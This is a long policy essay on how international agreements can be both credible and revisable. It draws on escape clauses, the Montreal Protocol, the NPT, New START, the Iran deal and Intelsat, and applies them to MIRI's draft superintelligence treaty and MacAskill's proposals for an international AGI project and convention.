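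It also helps to change some parts of a rule more often than others. A company can use good safety testers under almost any version of an AI law, but it may have to discard software built around a particular form when that form changes. Legislators could therefore keep the basic duty to test models fairly stable and let regulators update the tests every year.

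## Can a binding agreement be both credible and revisable?

A company that expects legislators to drop a rule will put off complying with it, and governments treat shaky international agreements the same way. If China's leaders suspected that the United States might abandon a joint limit on AI training, they would have good reason to keep their own programme ready to restart, and American officials would take that as evidence of bad faith. No court can reliably force a powerful state to keep its word. Each party to an AI agreement therefore needs reason to believe that the others will still be bound in a few years, although nobody can say today which limits will make sense by then.

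### Why the freedom to revise can weaken a promise

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described time inconsistency, a problem in which the best plan to announce today may stop being the best plan once people have acted on it. Patents are one of their examples. A government that wants inventions promises inventors a temporary monopoly. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it, so the government is tempted to cancel the patent. Inventors foresee this and invent less. This can happen even when the government is honest and well informed, as long as it is free to do whatever looks best at the time, which is why Kydland and Prescott preferred fixed rules.

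AI regulators could have this problem with accident reports. Suppose an agency promises not to punish companies for anything they report. When a company reports a serious accident, the public is angry, and the agency is tempted to impose a fine and already has the evidence. Companies that expect this will report as little as they can, so the agency might learn more if it were unable to break its promise.

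The philosopher Jon Elster compared such commitments to the story of Ulysses, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The sailors had wax in their ears, so he could not persuade them to release him early, and they were to untie him once the ship had passed. Elster later became more sceptical about applying the story to constitutions. The people who write a constitution mostly bind others, including people not yet born, and there is no one outside a society to enforce its commitments.

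Douglass North and Barry Weingast studied a government that bound itself successfully. English kings sometimes failed to repay their debts, and Charles II suspended payments to his bankers in 1672. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament, where many of the government's lenders had seats or friends, gained much firmer control of the crown's finances. North and Weingast reported in 1989 that the government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, which they took as a sign that lenders now trusted it. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that the government kept paying high interest for decades, so this trust must have grown more slowly than the debt.

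Parliament could still change taxes and spending every year. Lenders were safer because a default now needed the consent of people who would lose money from it. A promise can therefore be credible even if its terms can change, as long as the party tempted to break it can't change the terms alone.

### How an exit can strengthen an agreement

In *The optimal design of international trade institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that escape clauses make agreements more durable and easier to reach. An escape clause lets a party suspend an obligation under stated conditions or in exchange for a stated penalty. In their model, governments set trade barriers each year without knowing when voters or industries will put them under unusual pressure. A government under such pressure can temporarily break the rules if it accepts a penalty agreed beforehand.

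Suppose a state would gain 4 by breaking an agreement in an ordinary year, but would lose 30 by complying in a rare crisis. If the penalty for suspending its obligations is 15, the state complies in ordinary years because the penalty exceeds the gain. In a crisis, it accepts the penalty to avoid the larger loss, then returns to the agreement afterwards. If the penalty were below 4, the state would gain by breaking the agreement every year. A penalty above 30 would give it reason to comply even during a disaster, though it might stop obeying altogether.

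The exit also makes the state more willing to sign. If a crisis comes once in 20 years on average, the state loses 1.5 a year by complying through every crisis, or 0.75 by paying the penalty each time. If it expects to gain 1 a year from the agreement before these losses, it would refuse the strict version and accept the flexible one. *Flexibility in International Agreements*, a review of research on such clauses, describes a common alternative, in which negotiators weaken the whole treaty until the most reluctant states will accept it.

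A fixed price also spares everyone from having to judge whether a crisis is real, because a state that isn't in one will not want to pay. In practice, escape clauses usually set conditions as well, and the price can come late. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel under a trade clause that allows temporary protection against a damaging surge in imports. Judges at the World Trade Organization found that he had not met the conditions, and the EU prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003. The United States had protected its steel industry for 21 months at little cost, but it had stayed in the trade system.

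Penalties deter secret cheating only if the chance of discovery is high enough. With a penalty of 15 and a 20 percent chance of discovery, a state that gains 4 by cheating expects to lose only 3. The chance of discovery has to exceed about 27 percent before the expected penalty outweighs the gain. Negotiators can also penalize secret cheating more heavily than open suspension, so that a state in trouble has a reason to suspend openly.

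Governments use flexible terms far more often than the usual advice to tie one's hands would suggest. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most have an end date, including more than 80 percent of the economic agreements but only just over half of the environmental ones. Across the whole sample, 19 percent have escape clauses and 70 percent let parties withdraw. Only 13 agreements have none of these three features.

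Koremenos (2005) argues in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* that end dates work as a kind of insurance. A state that cannot predict how an agreement will affect it may refuse a permanent commitment but accept a ten-year one, after which the parties can renegotiate with better information. The record of particular treaties is better evidence of whether flexible terms work than their popularity, which does not prove that they do, since governments may also choose them because they do not intend to give up much.

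| Agreement | Planned duration | Who can change its limits | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Unlimited | Two-thirds of the parties, for chemicals it already covers | One year's notice, after an initial four years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Each party, by ratifying an amendment | Three months' notice |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five more | Both governments, with fresh ratification for anything substantial | Three months' notice |
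| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Main limits end after 10 to 25 years | All the participants together | No agreed procedure |

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments that signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer (1987) agreed to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. Scientists soon found that the damage to the ozone layer was worse than they had thought, and companies found substitutes faster than expected. In 1990 the parties decided to end the use of CFCs in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline to 1996.

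The parties to the Montreal Protocol could move quickly because they can tighten a limit without each country ratifying the change. Experts first assess the evidence, and the parties receive any proposal at least six months before they meet. They try to agree by consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The new limit normally binds every party six months after official notice. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the changes of November 1992 bound all parties and took effect the following September.

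A government that accepts this procedure could be bound by a limit it voted against. It can tolerate that risk because the procedure covers only chemicals it has already agreed to control. Adding another chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties agreed in 2016 to add HFCs, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate. That amendment took effect in 2019, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022. A country can also leave, but the Protocol restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, which gives members a reason to stay.

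Violating the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs brings modest gains and does damage slowly. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, monitoring stations detected the increase, and researchers traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The world could tolerate the several years it took to find and correct the problem, so the Protocol's success is weak evidence for how well agreements would work where one violation could be decisive.

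### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, to last indefinitely. Italy and West Germany were reluctant to give up these weapons forever while other countries kept them, especially as they could not be sure how long American protection would last. The negotiators compromised on an initial term of 25 years. A majority of the parties would then decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but they could not choose to let it end at that point.

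In 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. In return, the states without nuclear weapons obtained a stronger system of reviews every five years and a set of disarmament goals, including a ban on nuclear tests. The treaty's original end date had worked much as Koremenos's theory predicts, since it brought in hesitant states and gave them 25 years to see whether the treaty served them.

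Those states gave up most of their bargaining power when they agreed to the indefinite extension. The nuclear powers have not met all the goals they accepted then and at later conferences, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement from campaigners to that year's conference. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without agreement. The nuclear powers face no fixed penalty for missing a disarmament goal, which corresponds to a penalty of zero in the example above. A series of shorter extensions would have kept up the pressure on the nuclear powers, but might also have led some states to prepare for the treaty's end by developing bomb technology.

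North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a formal notice period can do little to restrain a state. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, suspended it a day before it was due to take effect, and claimed in January 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Sanctions did not stop it from building nuclear weapons.

### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, with the option of a five-year extension, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Presidents Biden and Putin agreed to the extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The treaty allowed only one such extension.

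New START inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but American officials reported that it stayed under the limits until the treaty ended, according to *After New START* (2026). In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two countries did not agree to this. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day, President Trump said he wanted a new treaty and called the old one a bad deal that was being "grossly violated", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty’s End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026). Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September 2026, when the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms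 Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

The treaty ended on schedule, as intended, but its drafters had assumed that the two governments would be able to negotiate a successor when they needed one. An end date is risky for an agreement between rivals because it may arrive when they are least able to cooperate. A treaty that continued until one side gave notice might have survived 2026, since neither president would have had to do anything to keep it. But the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, and the United States still left it in 2019, citing Russian violations.

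### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Most of the limits were set to expire. Iran would operate no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for ten years. For 15 years it would keep its enriched uranium far below weapons grade and its stockpile under 300 kilograms. Inspectors would monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore for 25. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

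Critics of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal said Iran could obey every limit, wait for the limits to expire, and then legally build a large uranium enrichment industry. Supporters replied that Iran would never have accepted permanent limits, that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still bind it after they expired, and that ten or fifteen years of limits were worth having. Both sides had a point. An end date is most useful when the parties expect to learn something or trust each other more by then, and much less useful if one of them can simply prepare for the day the limits end.

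President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, less than three years after it was reached, when its main limits still had years to run. The limits' expiry dates were among his reasons, so they did weaken the deal by reducing its political support in Washington. But the United States could leave easily because the deal was a political agreement that the Senate had never ratified, and its participants had set no penalty for American withdrawal. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

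The negotiators had planned more carefully for an Iranian violation. If a participant complained, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions that September, though Iran, Russia and China disputed the validity of the move. The procedure made it easy to punish Iran but did nothing to hold the United States to its commitments.

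### The draft agreement against premature superintelligence

No government has agreed to limit the training of advanced AI, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a possible treaty to do so in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, a research institute that thinks superintelligence is likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. They concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

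The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in American state laws. DeepSeek's V3, which was too small for any existing threshold, would have been illegal. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The draft would also ban research that would make superintelligence easier to build or violations harder to detect.

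An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto any change. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but could not vote.

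Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement can respond faster if few parties have to consent to changes. That is true when the United States and China agree, but India or France would have much less protection than a country has under the Montreal Protocol, where developing countries as a group can block a new limit. India and France might reasonably fear that the two leading AI powers would write exemptions for themselves.

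Scher and colleagues also see the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits. The rule protects the written limit, but a fixed limit becomes looser in effect every year as training methods improve. The ban on research is meant to prevent those improvements. If the ban failed, either country could keep the outdated limit by vetoing a change. The drafters could reduce this danger by letting an emergency reduction stand until both countries agreed to reverse it.

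The veto causes more trouble with inspections. The draft requires the council's consensus to inspect a suspected secret site, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The council would also need consensus to find that either had broken the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled their inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, which would help them detect cheating. But a country that found something suspicious and was refused an inspection would have to accept the refusal or act alone.

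A country could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. It would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it withdrew, other countries could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence, with measures ranging from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

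These terms would make leaving worse for a small country than enduring almost any crisis. The consequences for the United States or China are uncertain, because only the other could enforce the terms, and trying to do so might start a war. The draft therefore places the tightest constraints on the countries least likely to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures for parties that worry about withdrawal, such as switches that would let each of the two powers permanently disable the other's chips. Such switches would be hard to ignore, but a government might use one in an unrelated dispute, or hackers might find it.

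The agreement would have unlimited duration. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say it should last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. They suggest conditions for ending it, including several years of success in solving alignment problems, broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. The draft's articles omit these conditions, so nobody would have a duty to check whether they had been met. Either of the two powers could prolong the ban by withholding consent, and a country that had fallen behind in AI might be glad to do so.

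### Why AI makes commitment harder

The nuclear treaties limited weapons that changed slowly. Negotiators could count missiles in 2010 and expect the count to mean roughly the same in 2020. An AI threshold may need to change within a year, and AI progress can come in jumps. Parties to an AI agreement would have to renegotiate its most important thresholds often, and each renegotiation would give a dissatisfied government a chance to demand something in return for its consent.

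Secret violations would also be harder to find. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips needs as much electricity as a small city and shows up in satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect great difficulty with those that have fewer than 100. A better training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads or on an ordinary computer. Chips with built-in, secure monitoring could help, but the drafters think they would take another two to five years to develop.

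The greatest difficulty is the potential gain from cheating. An escape clause needs a penalty larger than the ordinary gain from cheating and smaller than the loss from complying in a crisis. In the example, any penalty between 4 and 30 works. If a secret project could bring a lasting military advantage worth 1,000, a penalty below 30 would not deter it, and a penalty above 30 would make using the escape clause worse than complying, even in a crisis. If the project had a 50% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed 2,000. The other parties might also be unable to collect it, because the cheater would by then be stronger than they are.

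Leaving openly could be just as dangerous. The drafters calculate that a centre with 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours, so a year's notice offers little protection if the departing country keeps its chips. Their demand that a country give up its chips before leaving makes more sense than a fine, because it removes most of the gain from leaving instead of trying to outweigh it.

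These arguments assume that superintelligence is achievable soon and would be decisive. If AI instead brings large but gradual benefits that several countries share, a year of cheating gains a state little, and an ordinary escape clause could work. Governments do not know which will happen, and they may disagree about it. A state that expects a decisive advantage has the most to gain from cheating, though cheating would also look most dangerous to it if it feared that nobody could control the resulting system.

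Scher and colleagues would build up to their agreement in stages. The two powers would begin with hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, then test ways of verifying limits before accepting any. A promise broken at that stage would do little harm, and the other side would learn a lot from it. This early testing is probably more useful than any penalty clause, although good behaviour when the stakes are low is weak evidence of how a government will behave when they are high. AI agents trained to obey a treaty might one day make cheating harder, but nobody can yet verify their compliance well enough to rely on them.

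### What to fix and what to leave adjustable

Negotiators could make the verification and amendment procedures hard to change, and leave thresholds and lists easy to adjust. Each government would then know that others could inspect it and that nobody could rewrite the limits alone. Governments could still update the limits as the technology changed.

The Montreal Protocol supports this division for numerical limits, but less clearly for lists of what is restricted. Its parties let a majority tighten the limit on a chemical already covered, but each kept the right to refuse controls on a new chemical, because those could affect a different industry. An AI agreement might similarly let a technical body add a new training method to a list of restricted ones, but require national consent before extending the agreement from training to the everyday use of AI models.

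Nuclear inspections show a problem with fixing verification methods in an agreement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors mostly checked the material that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had run a large secret programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency wrote a stronger inspection agreement in 1997, but the parties had no way to replace the obsolete method for everyone, because each state could choose whether to accept the new agreement. Negotiators should therefore fix the right to inspect and the duty to cooperate, and let the methods change. Scher and colleagues allow their technical body to update its methods, which would matter a great deal if developers learned to train powerful models on a few ordinary chips.

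New START shows that inspections can stop while the treaty allowing them remains in force. Its limits then depended on satellites and each government's own interest in restraint, which were apparently enough for a few years. They might not be enough for AI, where a single violation could matter more and satellites reveal less. An AI agreement could require large data centres to stop training whenever inspectors lose access, so that neither side gains from obstructing inspections.

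Thresholds also need some protection, because a large enough change in a number can destroy an agreement without touching its principles. Raising the draft's limit from 10^24 to 10^28 operations would legalise training runs far larger than any that existed when it was written. A technical body could be allowed to lower a threshold a lot, perhaps tenfold in a year, but to raise it only twofold without a formal amendment. This rule would suit an agreement meant to prevent extinction, but not one for ordinary AI products, where a limit that is too strict does more harm than one that is too loose.

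Negotiators should also fix the terms for ending the agreement. They could write the conditions for lifting the ban into the treaty and have independent scientists report on them every few years. They could also set a fixed date for a decision, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, or call the first agreement interim, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. If the ban stayed in force until the parties reached a decision, a diplomatic quarrel could not end it by accident. But a country that benefited from the ban could then block every proposal to lift it. Negotiators could prevent that by letting a majority decide for everyone, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for its extension, though the United States and China would probably refuse to let other countries outvote them.

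## Can an interim agreement on advanced AI stay interim?

In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an agreement creating Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The agreement postponed their hardest arguments by obliging them to negotiate the organisation's permanent terms later. When they did, the United States gave up much of its control, as it had expected to. MacAskill would like governments to do something similar with AGI, but the reasons the countries kept their promise in the 1970s may not apply.

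### The terms of 1964

In 1962, when American companies led the world in satellite technology and Europe depended on American rockets, Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite system with other countries. Pelton (2025), who worked for both COMSAT and Intelsat, recalls in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that the US government first thought of signing a separate deal with each country. European governments formed a bloc and insisted on an international organisation. Interim terms suited both sides. According to Hadar (1991), in *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements*, the Europeans were too weak to demand equal control, but they saw American dominance as a passing phase and did not want to make it permanent.

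Each Intelsat member's votes matched its share of the investment, which negotiators based on international telephone traffic. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the American share at 60.1 percent. That share would shrink as other countries joined, but never below 50.5 percent, because newcomers could hold only 17 percent between them.

The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. On fourteen kinds of important decision, such as budgets, launches and the type of satellite, it also needed the support of other members with 12.5 percentage points of the vote. Under the treaty text in HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), that requirement fell to 8.5 points for some decisions if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia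 together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could delay the United States on those decisions but could not stop it if those three sided with it.

Members made most decisions unanimously, though sometimes only after an argument. Pelton describes one argument over a satellite that NASA wanted quickly for its crewed space flights. The Swiss delegate, Reinhold Steiner, objected that it would delay a much larger satellite that Switzerland could use. The American chairman persuaded the committee to build NASA's satellite first.

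The interim agreement would remain in force until permanent terms replaced it, so a member that liked it could gain by dragging out the talks. The drafters tried to limit this with a timetable. The governing committee had to report on the options by 1 January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and members would aim to have the new terms in force by the start of 1970. Those terms had to protect existing investments and give every member a say in general policy.

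### The talks of 1969 to 1971

The conference opened in February 1969. In Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who later led the American delegation, recalled that its first head thought one meeting might be enough, but the talks took 27 months. Japan and Australia offered a package of compromises in 1970 that settled many of the disputes, and negotiators agreed on the text in May 1971. It took effect in February 1973, three years late, by which time the United States had enjoyed the interim terms for eight and a half years.

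Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the board, however much it used the satellites. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors. The United States could still defeat a proposal under the first rule, since the others had only 60 percent between them. But the others could then pass it under the second rule, so the United States needed three other governors to block it.

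COMSAT also lost its job as manager. It kept most of the work for a six-year transition and had to stop by February 1979, as Whalen notes in *Aerosat, A Case Study of Failure*. Countries could also set up regional satellite systems. Intelsat's members would give an opinion on whether a new system would do the organisation serious economic harm, but they could not forbid it.

### Why the United States kept its promise

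The United States had already obtained what it most wanted. Its government sought a quick, visible victory in the space race and preferred satellites that stay above one point on the equator, because these could serve poorer countries with cheaper ground stations. The telephone company AT&T was planning a different system, mainly for rich countries. Control in the first few years let the Americans settle this choice. Hadshar argues that they willingly traded later influence for speed and power over these early decisions.

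The Americans expected their influence to decline anyway. Intelsat had 11 members at the start, 69 when the talks opened and 79 when they ended. American use of the satellites was growing, but more slowly than everyone else's. Washburn thought COMSAT's managers saw the change as inevitable, although its chairman, James McCormack, seemed to take it as a personal defeat. France and Germany were also developing their own satellites, which made a European threat to go elsewhere more believable than in 1964.

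The most important reason may be that an international telephone network is of little use unless other countries join it. The United States needed other governments to build ground stations, or let Americans build them, and to reserve radio frequencies for satellites in a body where every country had one vote. If it had refused to renegotiate, it could have kept its satellites but lost the connection to many of the people Americans wanted to call. Breaking the promise would have hurt the United States more than keeping it, which is the usual condition for a credible commitment.

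However, the United States gave up less than the voting rules suggest, because Europe still had no reliable rocket for large satellites. In January 1971 U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, explained American policy to COMSAT's president in his *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*. The United States would promise to launch a European regional satellite only if two-thirds of Intelsat's members approved it, and Johnson saw only a very remote chance of approval if Washington objected. He also had reasons to be generous that were unrelated to telecommunications, since he wanted European money for the American space programme after Apollo.

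### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill sets out his plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the note closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications and does not plan to take the research further. He is sure that many of the details are wrong, and he only tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which either already share intelligence or are essential to the supply chain for AI chips. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members could train a model with more than 10^27 operations outside the project only if the project approved, and inspectors would check that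 the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project could change this threshold later.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1 percent, never below 50.5 | At most 40 percent | 52 percent |
| Important decisions | United States plus 12.5 points | Two-thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
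| Who does the work | COMSAT as manager | International staff, after a transition | AI companies under contract |
| Next set of terms | Conference due in early 1969 | No set date | Within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if sooner |

The summary and the attached draft treaty set different thresholds for major decisions. The summary requires agreement from two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies may buy shares under the plan but may not vote, and MacAskill does not specify what happens to the votes attached to their shares. If companies bought the whole 23 percent set aside for non-founders and those votes were removed from the total, the United States would have 52 of every 77 remaining votes, or 67.5 percent. It could then make every major decision alone, including amending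 the treaty to cancel the deadline for renegotiation.

Putting the founders' rule into the treaty would easily fix this. But the draft also lacks most of the procedures set in 1964. It doesn't require anyone to write a report or call a conference, and it sets only a deadline for the new negotiations. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived. Since MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people, a system could give its owners great military power some years before the five-year period began.

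### When the strongest member no longer needs the others

Europe's bargaining position improved between 1964 and 1971, as everyone had expected, but with AGI the allies' position may be strongest at the start. The United States now relies on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and foreign researchers. Hadshar acknowledges that this dependence could end if the United States built its own chip industry or already owned enough chips, and that a country whose lead was growing might not trade away later influence.

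Suppose the project is worth 100 a year with everyone taking part. The United States gets 52 of that under the interim terms and would get 40 under new ones. If it refuses to renegotiate, the partners leave. If it could earn only 30 alone, it does better to accept the 40. But if five years of AGI have enabled it to earn 90 alone, it gains 50 a year by breaking its promise to renegotiate. The partners can foresee this in the first year, so they should give little weight to a promise that the United States must keep only after bargaining power has shifted in its favor.

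Hadshar expects the enormous benefits of AGI to make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth a great deal. This is persuasive about money, because a country that had become a hundred times richer might give away a tenth of its income without much hardship. Control is harder to share because a member either can or cannot overrule the others, and a government that feared its rivals might keep control even at great expense.

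Competition also helped to keep Intelsat open to change. In the 1985 interview, Washburn was proud that nobody had asked to amend the permanent agreement. "We apparently foresaw just about everything", he said. But American regulators had just approved the first private competitors, and private satellite companies and fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business in the 1980s and 1990s. Its members turned it into a private company in 2001, after 28 years under the permanent agreement, and a rival, SES, bought it in July 2025.

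Intelsat for AGI would ban that sort of competition among its members and exclude countries that ignored the ban from AI trade. MacAskill's reason is that a project with no close rivals could slow down at dangerous moments, and he thinks even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable. But he also argues for American membership on the grounds that the plan "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI". The ban would also leave members with no other system to turn to if the renegotiation failed.

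### Shared switches and divided weights

MacAskill includes two technical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and all of them would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could access. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

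Cryptographers know how to do the second of these for stored files. The project would encrypt the weights with a secret number and divide the number into nine pieces, so that any six pieces recreate it and any five reveal nothing about it. The simplest version of this method uses a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each member gets one point on the line. Two members can draw the line and read off the secret, but one member cannot, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To require six members instead of two, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

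However, a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Special chips might hide them from the staff, but a government that controlled the building could spend years trying to break that protection. Instead of stealing the weights, it could also hire the project's engineers, who would know how to train the model again. A training run that took three months on all the project's computers would take about six on the American half.

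MacAskill does not say how many of the nine countries would have to agree to use a switch. If it took all nine, the United States could block its use by refusing. If any one country could use it, hackers or a reckless leader could shut down the project from any of the nine. If the chance of this were 1 percent in each country each year, the total chance would be about 9 percent a year. Requiring any three countries would cut it to less than 1 in 10,000 a year, if the failures were independent, and would still let the others act without American consent.

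Even a well-designed switch gets harder to use as people come to depend on the model. Five years after AGI, the partners' hospitals, banks and power grids might run on the model, so shutting it down would hurt them as much as the United States. A host country could also disconnect the switches before announcing that it was leaving. The safeguards are therefore probably strongest in the first year or two and weakest when the renegotiation is due. Members could use them while they still work, for example by withholding their parts of the key from each new model until talks on the permanent terms have made the agreed progress. The United States might refuse to join on those conditions, but its response would be informative.

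### Countries that stay outside

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for at least the organization's first two decades. In 1971 it launched a rival, Intersputnik, which stayed small and posed no threat. An AGI project outside the agreement could endanger everyone, especially if its developers neglected safety to catch up, so MacAskill's proposal requires outsiders to accept the ban on large training runs.

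Countries that did so would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of a 10 percent reserve of shares. Half of this reserve would be divided equally among countries and half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would get less than 1 percent of the project's shares from the reserve. MacAskill encourages China to become a member and does not make Taiwan a founder, partly to make this easier. But even if China bought all 23 percent of the shares available to non-founders, it would have only about a quarter of the votes, too few to block a major decision.

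It is hard to see why China would give up its own frontier AI to join unless it had already fallen hopelessly behind. The promise about sovereignty would matter most to a weak country, which could do the least if members broke it. Being cut off from AI trade might just as easily lead China to spend more on its own project as to join. MIRI's draft treaty has the opposite problem, because it satisfies China by giving it a veto over everything. France might also object, since it would not be a founder and Washburn remembered its delegation as one of the most difficult in 1969.

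MacAskill accepts that the plan is unfair to most of the world but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any real international control. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology like electricity than to expect a sudden leap in its abilities. If they see it that way, they would join mainly to share costs. If they did expect a leap, other countries would too, and might threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or even to attack data centres. He adds that such threats need not be very believable, because the plan requires little of the United States. For the same reason, though, the plan would do little to restrain the United States, its strongest member.

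### A convention instead of a project

In a second note, which he also calls work in progress and does not plan to develop, MacAskill suggests that governments could for now agree only on when to negotiate. A panel of experts would monitor AI benchmarks, investment and economic data, and declare when the world was about to enter an intelligence explosion, a period when AI speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI, as dramatically as the industrial revolution did. The United States would promise in advance to respond to that declaration by stopping frontier development for one month and hosting a convention. Any country that verifiably stopped as well could send delegates.

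They would draft treaties on issues the new technology had made urgent, such as limits on AI development, new weapons, claims to resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and the protection of democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police. The United States would probably still have the final say, which MacAskill compares to its role in writing the United Nations Charter.

The convention has better timing than Intelsat for AGI. MacAskill wants the panel to act before any one country is far more powerful than the rest, while other countries can still make effective threats, such as refusing to supply essential equipment. The main bargaining would come before the shift in power instead of up to five years after it. Governments would also avoid committing today to voting shares and a list of founders that might make no sense in ten years.

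But the plan depends heavily on the panel. It has to wait until the danger is obvious enough for politicians to act, and still speak before one country has pulled ahead. If the time between those two points were six months and the panel met once a year, it would have an even chance of missing it. A panel that met every month would have a better chance of speaking in time, but its members might disagree, or the government that appointed them might not want to hear the answer. A commenter on the note pointed out that the panel could also wrongly declare an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark. Governments would lose only a month, but they might ignore the second warning. The same commenter worried that if no explosion ever came, everyone might wait for the convention and neglect dangers that had built up gradually.

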